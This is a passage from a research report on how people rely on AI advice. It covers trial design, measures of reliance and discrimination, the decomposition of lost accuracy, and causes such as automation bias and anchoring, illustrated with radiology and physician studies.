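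where *s*ₚ and *s*꜀ are the standard deviations of the gain between people and between cases, and *s*ᵣ is the remaining variation. Suppose these are 5, 20 and 45 percentage points:

| Radiologists | Scans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 60 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 240 | 1.8 points |

Quadrupling the number of scans would reduce the standard error more than using ten times as many radiologists. An analyst who treated all 1,200 pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of only 1.4 points and call a 5-point gain highly significant when it could easily be chance.

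Agarwal and colleagues allow for similarities among answers from the same radiologist and among answers about the same patient. Fogliato and colleagues allow only for similarities among answers from the same participant, so their margins of error don't cover how the results might differ with another set of images.

Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see the data. Agarwal and colleagues registered two chest abnormalities in advance as their main outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues report that seeing the advice immediately mostly affected findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported flagged noncritical findings 76% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 65% of the time when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that they added this analysis after seeing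 their results, so the pattern needs a new test before readers can find it reassuring.

The rules for excluding participants need the same treatment. Hussein Keke and colleagues recruited 150 people and excluded 20, mostly for inconsistent reports about using ChatGPT. That left 50 people in the group without ChatGPT and 41 and 39 in the two groups with it. If the groups started at 50 each, all 20 exclusions came from the ChatGPT groups, and the people left in them may no longer be comparable with those who worked alone.

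To claim complementarity, analysts can test the person with AI against the person alone and against the AI alone, and require a significant gain in both tests. That way, they don't have to pick the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether radiologists diagnose torn knee ligaments more accurately when an AI's answer appears beside the scan. The main outcome is the share of correct diagnoses, though the same plan works with the average payoff per patient. A pilot suggests that the radiologists would improve from 72% to 78% with the AI's answer, and that the AI alone would score 80%.

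The researchers draw 240 scans at random from last year's patients and have three specialists settle the truth for every one, including patients who never had surgery. They then assign 60 radiologists at random to two groups of 30:

| Group | Session 1 | Sessions 2 to 4 | Session 5, at least two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 60 scans alone | 180 new scans with advice | The scans from session 1, with advice |
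| Control | The same 60 scans alone | The same 180 scans alone | The scans from session 1, alone |

Before session 2, everyone practises on 20 other scans and is told the right answers. The advice group practises with the AI. Nobody gets feedback after that, because radiologists at these hospitals seldom learn the outcome.

The main comparison is between the two groups in sessions 2 to 4, adjusted for each radiologist's accuracy in session 1. Each radiologist sees the 180 scans in a different random order, so if the advice group's advantage shrinks between sessions 2 and 4, a change in the difficulty of the scans is unlikely to be the cause. In session 5, researchers can see which answers the radiologists change when they have advice. The control group's changes show how often radiologists change their minds without advice.

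The researchers also score the AI alone. For the automatic combination, they fit a formula to the answers from session 1 and apply it to the control group's answers in sessions 2 to 4.

If radiologists still differ by 5 points after the adjustment, and the effect of the advice varies by 20 points between scans, the standard error of the main comparison is about 2.1 points. That gives the trial roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points. The comparison with the AI alone has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm an expected shortfall of 2 points. The researchers should state this limit in advance and report a range for the difference. At $10 a reading, the 19,200 readings would cost $192,000.

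The trial stops when all 60 radiologists have finished session 5 or after six months, whichever comes first. Until then, nobody compares the groups' accuracy. Checking the results five times and stopping at the first significant difference would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The scans come from past patients, so stopping early would not protect anyone.

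## Measuring reliance and finding where performance is lost

Researchers can tell from a trial's final scores whether the advice helped, but not why the radiologist in the example got 78 scans right when the AI alone got 80. To find out, they need four facts about each scan: her first answer, the AI's answer, her final answer and the actual state of the knee. With these they can work out whether she follows the AI too rarely, too often or on the wrong scans.

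### The common measures

Most measures use only the cases on which the person and the AI disagree at first, which for the radiologist means 32 scans.

| Measure | Meaning | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | Share of right advice she accepts when her first answer is wrong | 10/20 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Share of her right first answers she keeps when the AI is wrong | 8/12 = 67% |
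| Reliance level, or switch fraction | Share of disagreements in which she ends with the AI's answer | 14/32 = 44% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Share of disagreements in which she ends with the right answer | 18/32 = 56% |
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final answers that match the AI's | 82/100 = 82% |

The two relative measures come from Schemmer and colleagues, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains how to count them case by case. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the two values together lead to complementarity. Whether they do depends on how many disagreements each party gets right, so two studies can report the same percentages and reach opposite results. With her self-reliance at 67%, the radiologist would need to accept more than 60% of the AI's right advice to beat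 it. Her present 50% would have been enough if she and the AI had each been right on 16 of the 32 disagreements.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The radiologist's hit rate is 50% and her false-alarm rate is 33%. In the standard version of the theory, two numbers summarise these rates:

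discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0 − (−0.43) = 0.43

bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = 0.22

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A positive bias means she leans towards rejecting advice. Someone who accepted 80% of the correct advice and 80% of the incorrect advice would have a discrimination of zero and a bias of −0.84.

When a study shows people the advice from the start, there are no first answers to count, so *Beyond AI advice* estimates the rates from a control group. Suppose the AI is right about a scan, and 60% of radiologists without advice are right about it, compared with 75% of those with advice. The advice has raised the share who are right by 15 points out of a possible 40, so the estimated hit rate is 38%. If fewer people agree with the AI with advice than without it, the method sets the rate to zero. This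 probably makes people look slightly too willing to accept advice, because it discards chance movements away from the AI's answer and keeps those toward it.

Numerical estimates need another measure, because people can move part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *weight of advice*, which comes from older research on how people use advice from other people:

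weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the appraiser first values the house at 280,000, sees the AI's 330,000 and settles on 300,000, the weight is 20/50, or 0.4. This measures only how far she moved. To judge whether she should have moved that far, we have to compare her average weight with the weight that would have given the smallest errors on past sales.

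### Agreement and reliance

The radiologist's agreement fraction of 82% overstates how often she defers to the AI. She had already given the same answer as the AI on 68 scans before she saw its advice, and she switched to its answer on only 14. A colleague whose first answers matched the AI's on 82 scans, and who then ignored its advice, would have the same agreement fraction.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Their final answers matched the single AI's in 80% of cases and the majority of the five AIs in 85%, a significant difference. No other measure of reliance rose significantly, so Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants did not rely more on a larger panel. They are right that higher agreement alone doesn't establish greater reliance, but their groups were too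 small to rule it out. The switch fraction rose from 33% to 40%, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 21.

### Following more often is not the same as choosing better

The two relative measures often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations based on similar examples accepted more correct advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case. They also kept fewer of their own correct answers than participants who saw no explanation. The simplest reading is that examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

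A single measure of reliance can hide whether people can tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of trials in which participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish right advice from wrong.

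A score for "appropriate reliance" can rise even when participants are no better at judging the advice, if the AI is right more often than wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of trials and participants follow its advice 6 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their score gains 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points from trials where the AI is right and loses 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points from trials where it is wrong, a net rise of 3 points. If the AI were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would not affect the score.

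### The trouble with hindsight

Researchers usually call reliance on an AI appropriate when people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the field has never defined the idea well. It distinguishes between grading people by how the advice turned out and grading them by whether following it was a good strategy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman) turns the second approach into a set of calculations.

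In the pilot record of knee scans, the AI was right on 15 of the 18 scans where only it saw a tear, and on 5 of the 14 where only the radiologist did. If the radiologist has no other information, her best policy is to follow the AI on the 18 scans and keep her own answer on the other 14.

Following that policy means accepting three wrong answers and rejecting five right ones. A researcher who grades each decision by its outcome would record three cases of over-reliance and five of under-reliance, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

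Grading by outcome can also make people seem to rely too much on AI when they would do better by always following it. The radiologist is wrong on 22 scans. She gives the same wrong answer as the AI on 12 of them and rejects a right answer on the other 10, so most of her errors look like over-reliance. But if she had followed the AI on every scan, she would have got 80 right instead of 78. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published work, where people with AI did worse than the AI alone, yet the researchers blamed the losses mainly on accepting wrong advice.

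Another weakness of such counts is that they give every mistake about when to rely on the AI the same weight. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right on a case, choosing the one less likely to be right does little harm. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoff, which in the knee example is the number of right answers.

### Splitting the loss in two

Their method compares the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and has to choose between the two answers. It uses four scores:

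| Score | How to find it | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | Always follow whichever party is better overall | 80 |
| Benchmark, R | Follow whichever party is more likely to be right, given what is visible | 84 |
| Best score at the person's own reliance level, Rᵐ | Follow the AI as often as the person did, but in the most promising cases | 81.3 |
| Actual score, B | Count the person's final answers | 78 |

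The benchmark is the score of the best policy above, which follows the AI in 18 of 32 disagreements, or 56%. Guo and colleagues call this rate the appropriate reliance level. A person who follows the AI less often than this under-relies on it, and one who follows it more often over-relies. The radiologist, at 44%, under-relies.

To find the best score at her own level, let the rational decision-maker follow the AI only 14 times. She would use all 14 on scans where the AI sees a tear, because it is right on 15/18 of those. On the remaining 4 scans of that kind, she would have to keep the radiologist's answer, which is right on 3/18. Adding the 60 shared right answers and the 9 from keeping the radiologist's answer on the other 14 scans, the expected score is

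60 + 14 × 15/18 + 4 × 3/18 + 9 = 81.3

The radiologist's shortfall of 6 points then has two parts. Following the AI too seldom costs 84 − 81.3 = 2.7 points. Following it on the wrong scans costs 81.3 − 78 = 3.3 points. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that choosing well between the two parties can add:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 2.7/4 = 0.67

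discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 3.3/4 = 0.83

The total of 1.5 is above 1 because she scores below the baseline. When the gap is small, dividing by it can make a trivial loss look large, so the loss in points is worth reporting too.

An analyst who wants to know where to intervene can also look at each kind of disagreement separately. Suppose the radiologist's 14 switches were divided like this:

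| Disagreement | Scans | Best policy | She follows the AI on | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees a tear, she doesn't | 18 | Follow the AI | 11 (right on 9) | 5 |
| She sees a tear, AI doesn't | 14 | Keep her answer | 3 (right on 1) | 1 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from tears she doesn't believe are there. Training would help most with those, even though poor discrimination accounted for slightly more of the loss than under-reliance in the overall split.

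The hardest part is estimating the benchmark. Real cases have so many details that each one may be unique. An analyst who treats every past case as its own pattern will conclude that a rational person would always have known whether to follow the AI. For the knee scans, this would give a benchmark of 92. The radiologist's shortfall would then be 14 points, 6 from following the AI too seldom and 8 from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues treat such an estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, much as sorting the scans into two kinds of disagreement gives 84, and check the result on cases they held back. They also recalculate everything on repeated random samples of the data to show how uncertain the scores are.

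The method also applies only when the person forms their own answer and looks at the AI's. It assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover an appraiser who settles on a figure in between. A large discrimination loss could mean that people misjudge when the AI is right or when they are right themselves. Guo and colleagues leave separating these two explanations to later work. They expect that most attempts to reduce one kind of loss will also affect the other.

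### Three published experiments, measured again

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and found a different problem in each.

The first was by Lai and Tan, who had people look for fake hotel reviews with several kinds of AI support. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by consulting their own judgment, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, since the accuracy figure is the same for every review, but it may have helped people decide how sure they had to be before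 overruling the AI.

The second was *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants achieved complementarity with or without explanations, but gained only a small part of what was possible. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the best policy would have, but almost all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Over-reliance may have done little harm partly because each question had four possible answers. A participant and the AI could disagree and both be wrong, in which case following the AI made no difference.

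If this is right, telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have improved their scores. Guo and colleagues suggest explaining when the AI tends to be right rather than how it reached its answer. Their main figures for all three experiments use the upper bound, which overstates how well anyone could have chosen, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others answered first, and the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose when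 to rely on the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments, because separating the two losses requires a first answer, and participants who saw the prediction immediately did not give one.

Participants in this experiment gave both a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction. With advice, their probabilities scored better than those of people without advice, but their yes-or-no predictions scored about the same. A study that collected only yes-or-no predictions would have missed the improvement.

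### What seven clinical studies show

Campagner and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate the simpler measures for seven studies of doctors, including the knee and spinal studies described earlier. The doctors answered, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. The studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a working AI tool, and the other five used a simulated one. The last two columns below come from these counts and cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

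| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Risk of bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
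| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

In the top four studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and there was no complementarity. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They point out that in all four studies, when doctors overrode the AI, they were wrong more often than right.

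But that can happen either because doctors correct too few of the AI's errors, as the trap implies, or because they override it too often when it is right. The second explanation fits the counts clearly better. Across the four studies, doctors rejected right advice and stayed wrong 1,339 times, but gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. Depending on the study, the AI was right in 56% to 68% of disagreements, and the doctors followed it in 13% to 32%.

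In the knee study, the most extreme example, doctors kept their wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right. They would have beaten the AI if they had accepted the AI's answer in 93 of those cases instead of 46 and still caught the same AI errors. They were also poor at telling right advice from wrong, accepting right advice only slightly more often.

Doctors accepted 9% to 15% of the AI's wrong advice in the four studies where it was stronger than they were, and 10%, 22% and 36% in the other three. The 36% comes from the colorectal study, where the AI was weaker than the doctors. If stronger AIs made doctors less likely to resist wrong advice, acceptance should have been higher in the first four studies.

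This counts against the dominance trap as an explanation of these results, but it doesn't rule out such a trap. The studies differed in their doctors, diseases and software, so they can't isolate the effect of the AI's accuracy. In all of them, doctors also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, which may make people stick with their first answer. A trap could still develop where doctors see the advice immediately or use it for years. A better test would give the same doctors AIs of different accuracy on the same cases.

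Doctors accepted correct advice far more often from the working tools than from the simulated ones. The rates were 81% and 77% for the two working tools, and 16% to 41% for the five simulated ones. Two working tools are too few to establish what caused the difference, but it is a reason for caution when using a simulated AI to estimate how often doctors will accept advice.

Some of the gains in these counts may also have had little to do with the advice. With advice, the doctors in the colitis study made 70 more correct decisions out of 4,336 than they had alone. Of these, 33 came from cases where doctor and AI had disagreed. The other 37 came from cases where they had given the same answer and the doctor then changed it, more often for the better than for the worse. Agreement from the AI gives a doctor little reason to change an answer, so some doctors may have done better because they looked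 at the case a second time. Without a control group that judged the cases twice with no AI, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the advice.

### One name, several measures

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found no standard way of measuring appropriate reliance. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched, but neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

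They sort the studies into three traditions with different labels for the same event. Ten studies followed what they call the traditional view, ten used the relative measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme based on how far the technology dominates its user.

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional view | Relative measures | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
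| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

"Over-reliance" can therefore describe someone who was wrong and took the right advice. Even researchers who agree on the label may divide by different totals. For the radiologist, three defensible calculations give these results:

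| Out of | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All scans on which the AI was wrong, or right | 12/20 = 60% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Disagreements in which the AI was wrong, or right | 4/12 = 33% | 10/20 = 50% |
| All disagreements | 4/32 = 12.5% | 10/32 = 31% |

Two of the three calculations suggest that under-reliance is her main problem. The third, which divides by all of the AI's wrong or right answers, makes over-reliance look like the main problem. Its 60% is high because it includes the 8 scans that she and the AI both got wrong from the start, where the advice changed nothing.

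Under another definition, from Campagner and colleagues, reliance is appropriate if people accept most of the right advice they get and reject most of the wrong advice. The doctors in the colitis study failed this test, because they rejected 345 pieces of right advice and accepted 174, but they still achieved complementarity.

Raees and Papangelis want the field to agree on standard measures. Until it does, researchers can publish the counts for all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, as Campagner and colleagues did. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they need, though they would also need the individual cases to estimate reliance and discrimination losses.

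### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is barely above the baseline | One party adds little to what the other provides | Whether the person has information the AI lacks, or could get some |
| The person follows the AI less often than the best policy would, and the reliance loss is large | Under-reliance | What the person knows about the AI's accuracy, and who is liable for errors |
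| The person follows the AI more often than the best policy would, and the reliance loss is large | Over-reliance | Whether the person forms a judgment before accepting the advice |
| The reliance level is about right, but the score is well below the benchmark | The person follows the AI in the wrong cases | Which visible kinds of disagreement account for the lost points |
| After a change to the display, people accept more right advice and more wrong advice | A general shift towards following the AI | Whether discrimination (d′) has changed |
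| Agreement rises but switching doesn't | More first answers that match the AI's, perhaps because the cases or the AI have changed | Agreement before people see the advice |
| Most errors follow wrong advice, but the AI alone scores higher | Errors that the person and the AI share, counted as over-reliance | The same count for disagreements only |
| Scores improve on cases where person and AI agreed at first | A second look at the case | A control group that answers twice without advice |

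## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

An appraiser values a house at 280,000, sees an AI's estimate of 330,000 and settles on 295,000. The appraiser has moved 15,000 of the 50,000 between the two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.3.

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate each of them usually is. Suppose her estimates have a typical error of 30,000, the AI's have one of 20,000, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the AI's estimate is then 30²/(30² + 20²), or 0.69, which gives her a typical error of 16,600. With a weight of 0.3 it is 21,800, which is worse than the 20,000 she would get by copying the AI.

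People usually err by giving advice too little weight. Tsuchiya and Baba, summarising earlier research, write that people often overvalue their own estimates and undervalue other people's advice. One plausible reason is that people know their own reasoning but not the adviser's.

An average weight of 0.3 can also come from someone who adopts the AI's figure for three houses in ten and ignores it for the rest. If she picks those houses at random, her typical error is 27,400. Researchers therefore need her individual estimates as well as the average weight.

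### Distrust of machines, or of any advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that people trust computers less than they should in some circumstances and too much in others. It cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the former, called algorithm aversion, and Logg and colleagues (2019) for the latter, called algorithm appreciation.

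Much of the evidence for algorithm aversion has another possible explanation. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that 82.5% of 833 surveyed students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm's, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should prevail. These answers are about who should decide, so they may reflect the students' views about responsibility more than their trust in software.

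*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports on doctors who examined patients' gullets for signs of disease with an AI's help. The doctors disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of all cases. Experienced examiners were more likely than others to change to a wrong answer, and they stayed more confident whether or not the AI was accurate. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as a possible cause, but the doctors might have treated a colleague's advice the same way.

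Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and another participant's answer 65% of the time. This difference may not reflect a preference for AI advice in itself, because the AI may have argued better and participants could reasonably expect it to know more physics than a fellow volunteer.

A cleaner test is to give everyone the same advice and change only the label. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under either label. If they had been averse to algorithms, wrong advice should have reduced their accuracy less when it was labelled as AI. However, each physician saw only eight cases, and the sample leaned towards less experienced physicians.

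Whether people accept AI advice also depends on the task. Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants advice from a single AI that was right 70% of the time in each of three tasks. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 54% of disagreements about a person's income, 43% of those about whether someone would want a second date, and 33% of those about whether a defendant would reoffend. Some participants said they couldn't let an AI take responsibility for a judgment about a defendant.

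These results suggest that people resist AI advice most when they are experts, when the stakes are high, or when the question seems to call for human feeling. They accept it most readily on factual questions outside their expertise. Only experiments that vary the source of the advice can show how much of this pattern is specific to AI.

### Automation bias, anchoring and the cost of checking

Automation bias is a tendency to give a computer's output too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gives an example from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms, and the researchers deliberately made the AI's suggested rating wrong on 12 of them. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced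 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These drops probably overstate the harm, because the readers would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without a suggestion. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice on another diagnostic task. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone and 53% with its advice.

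Even a loss of ten points doesn't prove that the clinicians gave the AI too much weight, because anyone who listens to a fallible adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice. To establish automation bias, researchers must show that the clinicians would have made better decisions across all the cases, including those where the AI was right, if they had given it less weight.

Anchoring has a similar effect, but it depends on what the person sees first. In the interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, some physicians used a system's recommendation as the starting point for their own judgment. Many others preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. A person's own first answer can also be an anchor, which would explain why some people reject good advice. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists followed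 the AI more often when they saw its answers from the start, which is consistent with anchoring. A stricter test would show people a number they know is random, because trust in the source couldn't explain any shift in their estimates.

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose that missing a minor finding costs a hospital as much as an hour of a radiologist's time, and that a careful check catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans, the expected gain from checking one is

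0.10 × 0.5 × 60 minutes = 3 minutes

A check is worth making if it takes two minutes but not if it takes five. If a better AI is wrong on only 2% of scans, the gain from checking falls to 36 seconds. The radiologist should then accept the advice without checking it, including on the scans where it turns out to be wrong.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites earlier work in which automation bias increased as the advice became harder to verify. We would expect this if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They should then check more when researchers raise the reward for accuracy or make checking quicker, whereas people who simply trust the AI too much have no such reason to change. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the AI slowed radiologists slightly. Saving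 effort is therefore unlikely to explain what went wrong there.

### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023, revised August 2026), radiologists judged chest X-rays no more accurately on average with an AI's probabilities than without them, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

The radiologists had little reason to dismiss the AI. Its developers had trained it on more than 224,000 X-rays, and before the experiment the radiologists saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% later described it as inaccurate. They also took its output into account, since seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%.

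Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure on their own, but less accurate when they were confident that an abnormality was absent. It also improved accuracy when it confidently predicted that nothing was wrong, and reduced accuracy when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would not lose accuracy in any of these situations.

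To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that allows for two kinds of error:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's report)ᵇ × (own odds)ᵈ

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the report points to the abnormality. A perfectly rational person has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is larger than *d*, she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own evidence, which is automation bias. If *b* is smaller, she gives it too little, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

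The second error is in the likelihood ratio itself. A radiologist makes it when she treats the AI's report as independent of what she has seen on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this *signal dependence neglect*, which includes the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model.

Automation neglect alone can't explain the losses. If *d* is 1, as it roughly was in these data, a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any change the AI makes to her decision is for the better. Counting shared evidence twice can push her too far, even if she also gives the AI too little weight.

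Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's report has a likelihood ratio of 8 in general, but only 2 given what she has already seen on the X-ray. The correct odds are therefore 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. If she ignores the overlap and gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by √8 instead of by 2 and gets 41%. With a treatment threshold of 40%, she treats a patient she should not treat. Telling her to trust the AI more would make the error worse, because at full weight she would get 67%.

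The data also fit this account. Even among patients with the same true diagnosis, radiologists working alone gave higher probabilities to the patients the AI scored higher, so the two were drawing on overlapping evidence. The best-fitting model combined automation neglect with signal dependence neglect.

A good fit doesn't establish how the radiologists were thinking, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. A direct test would be to show radiologists the same probability from two AIs, one that had read the same X-ray as they had and one that had used only blood tests. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own would adjust their estimate equally in both cases.

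### When the AI gives only a direction

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, note that this model beat 11 others in the first version of the radiology paper. They doubt that it describes how people respond to simpler advice. ("DGP" stands for "data-generating process", which here is the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.)

In one experiment, 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then recommended either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. On average, they moved their estimates 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved them furthest when the recommendation contradicted a firm opinion, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm opinion.

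The odds model instead predicts a larger change for someone at 50% than for someone at 5%. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises 50% to 75%, a change of 25 points, but raises 5% only to 14%, a change of 9. A constant weight of advice applied to probabilities comes closer to what participants did. If people move a fifth of the way towards a figure that fits the recommendation, such as 75%, someone at 5% moves 14 points and someone at 50% moves only 5.

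Kovach and colleagues found the same pattern whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. On average, people who already agreed with the AI stopped moving beyond a certain point, but only 47% of participants individually met the researchers' criteria for such a point.

If people respond this way, they move furthest from their initial judgment when they are surest of it. This resembles the harm to confident radiologists, but they saw probabilities rather than only a direction, so the cause may differ. Researchers can tell the two rules apart by recording how far people move from each starting probability.

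### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People might correct these errors with experience if they saw the results of following the advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered.

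| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated: "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, 0–100: "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 70 / 51 | 68 / 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the false labels look true. They gave an effective drug to more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive," so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

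That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered in both groups whatever the physician did. The ratings still differed by about 20 points, and physicians believed that a useless drug worked. This may be partly because they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, so they saw little of what happened without the drug.

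The experiments are weaker evidence about trust in AI specifically, because physicians may have been relying on labels in general. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same behaviour among members of the public, in experiments that didn't attribute the classification to an AI. In the first physician experiment, attitudes to AI didn't predict who followed the labels.

Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated, and medical training encourages them to follow established classifications. But these reasons justify their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

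To find out why physicians didn't learn that the labels were false, an experimenter could choose at random which patients get the drug. If the physicians then recognised the error, their own choices about whom to treat must have hidden it from them. If they didn't, the experimenter could show them a finished table of recovery rates. Anyone who still believed the labels would be trusting the AI over clear evidence.

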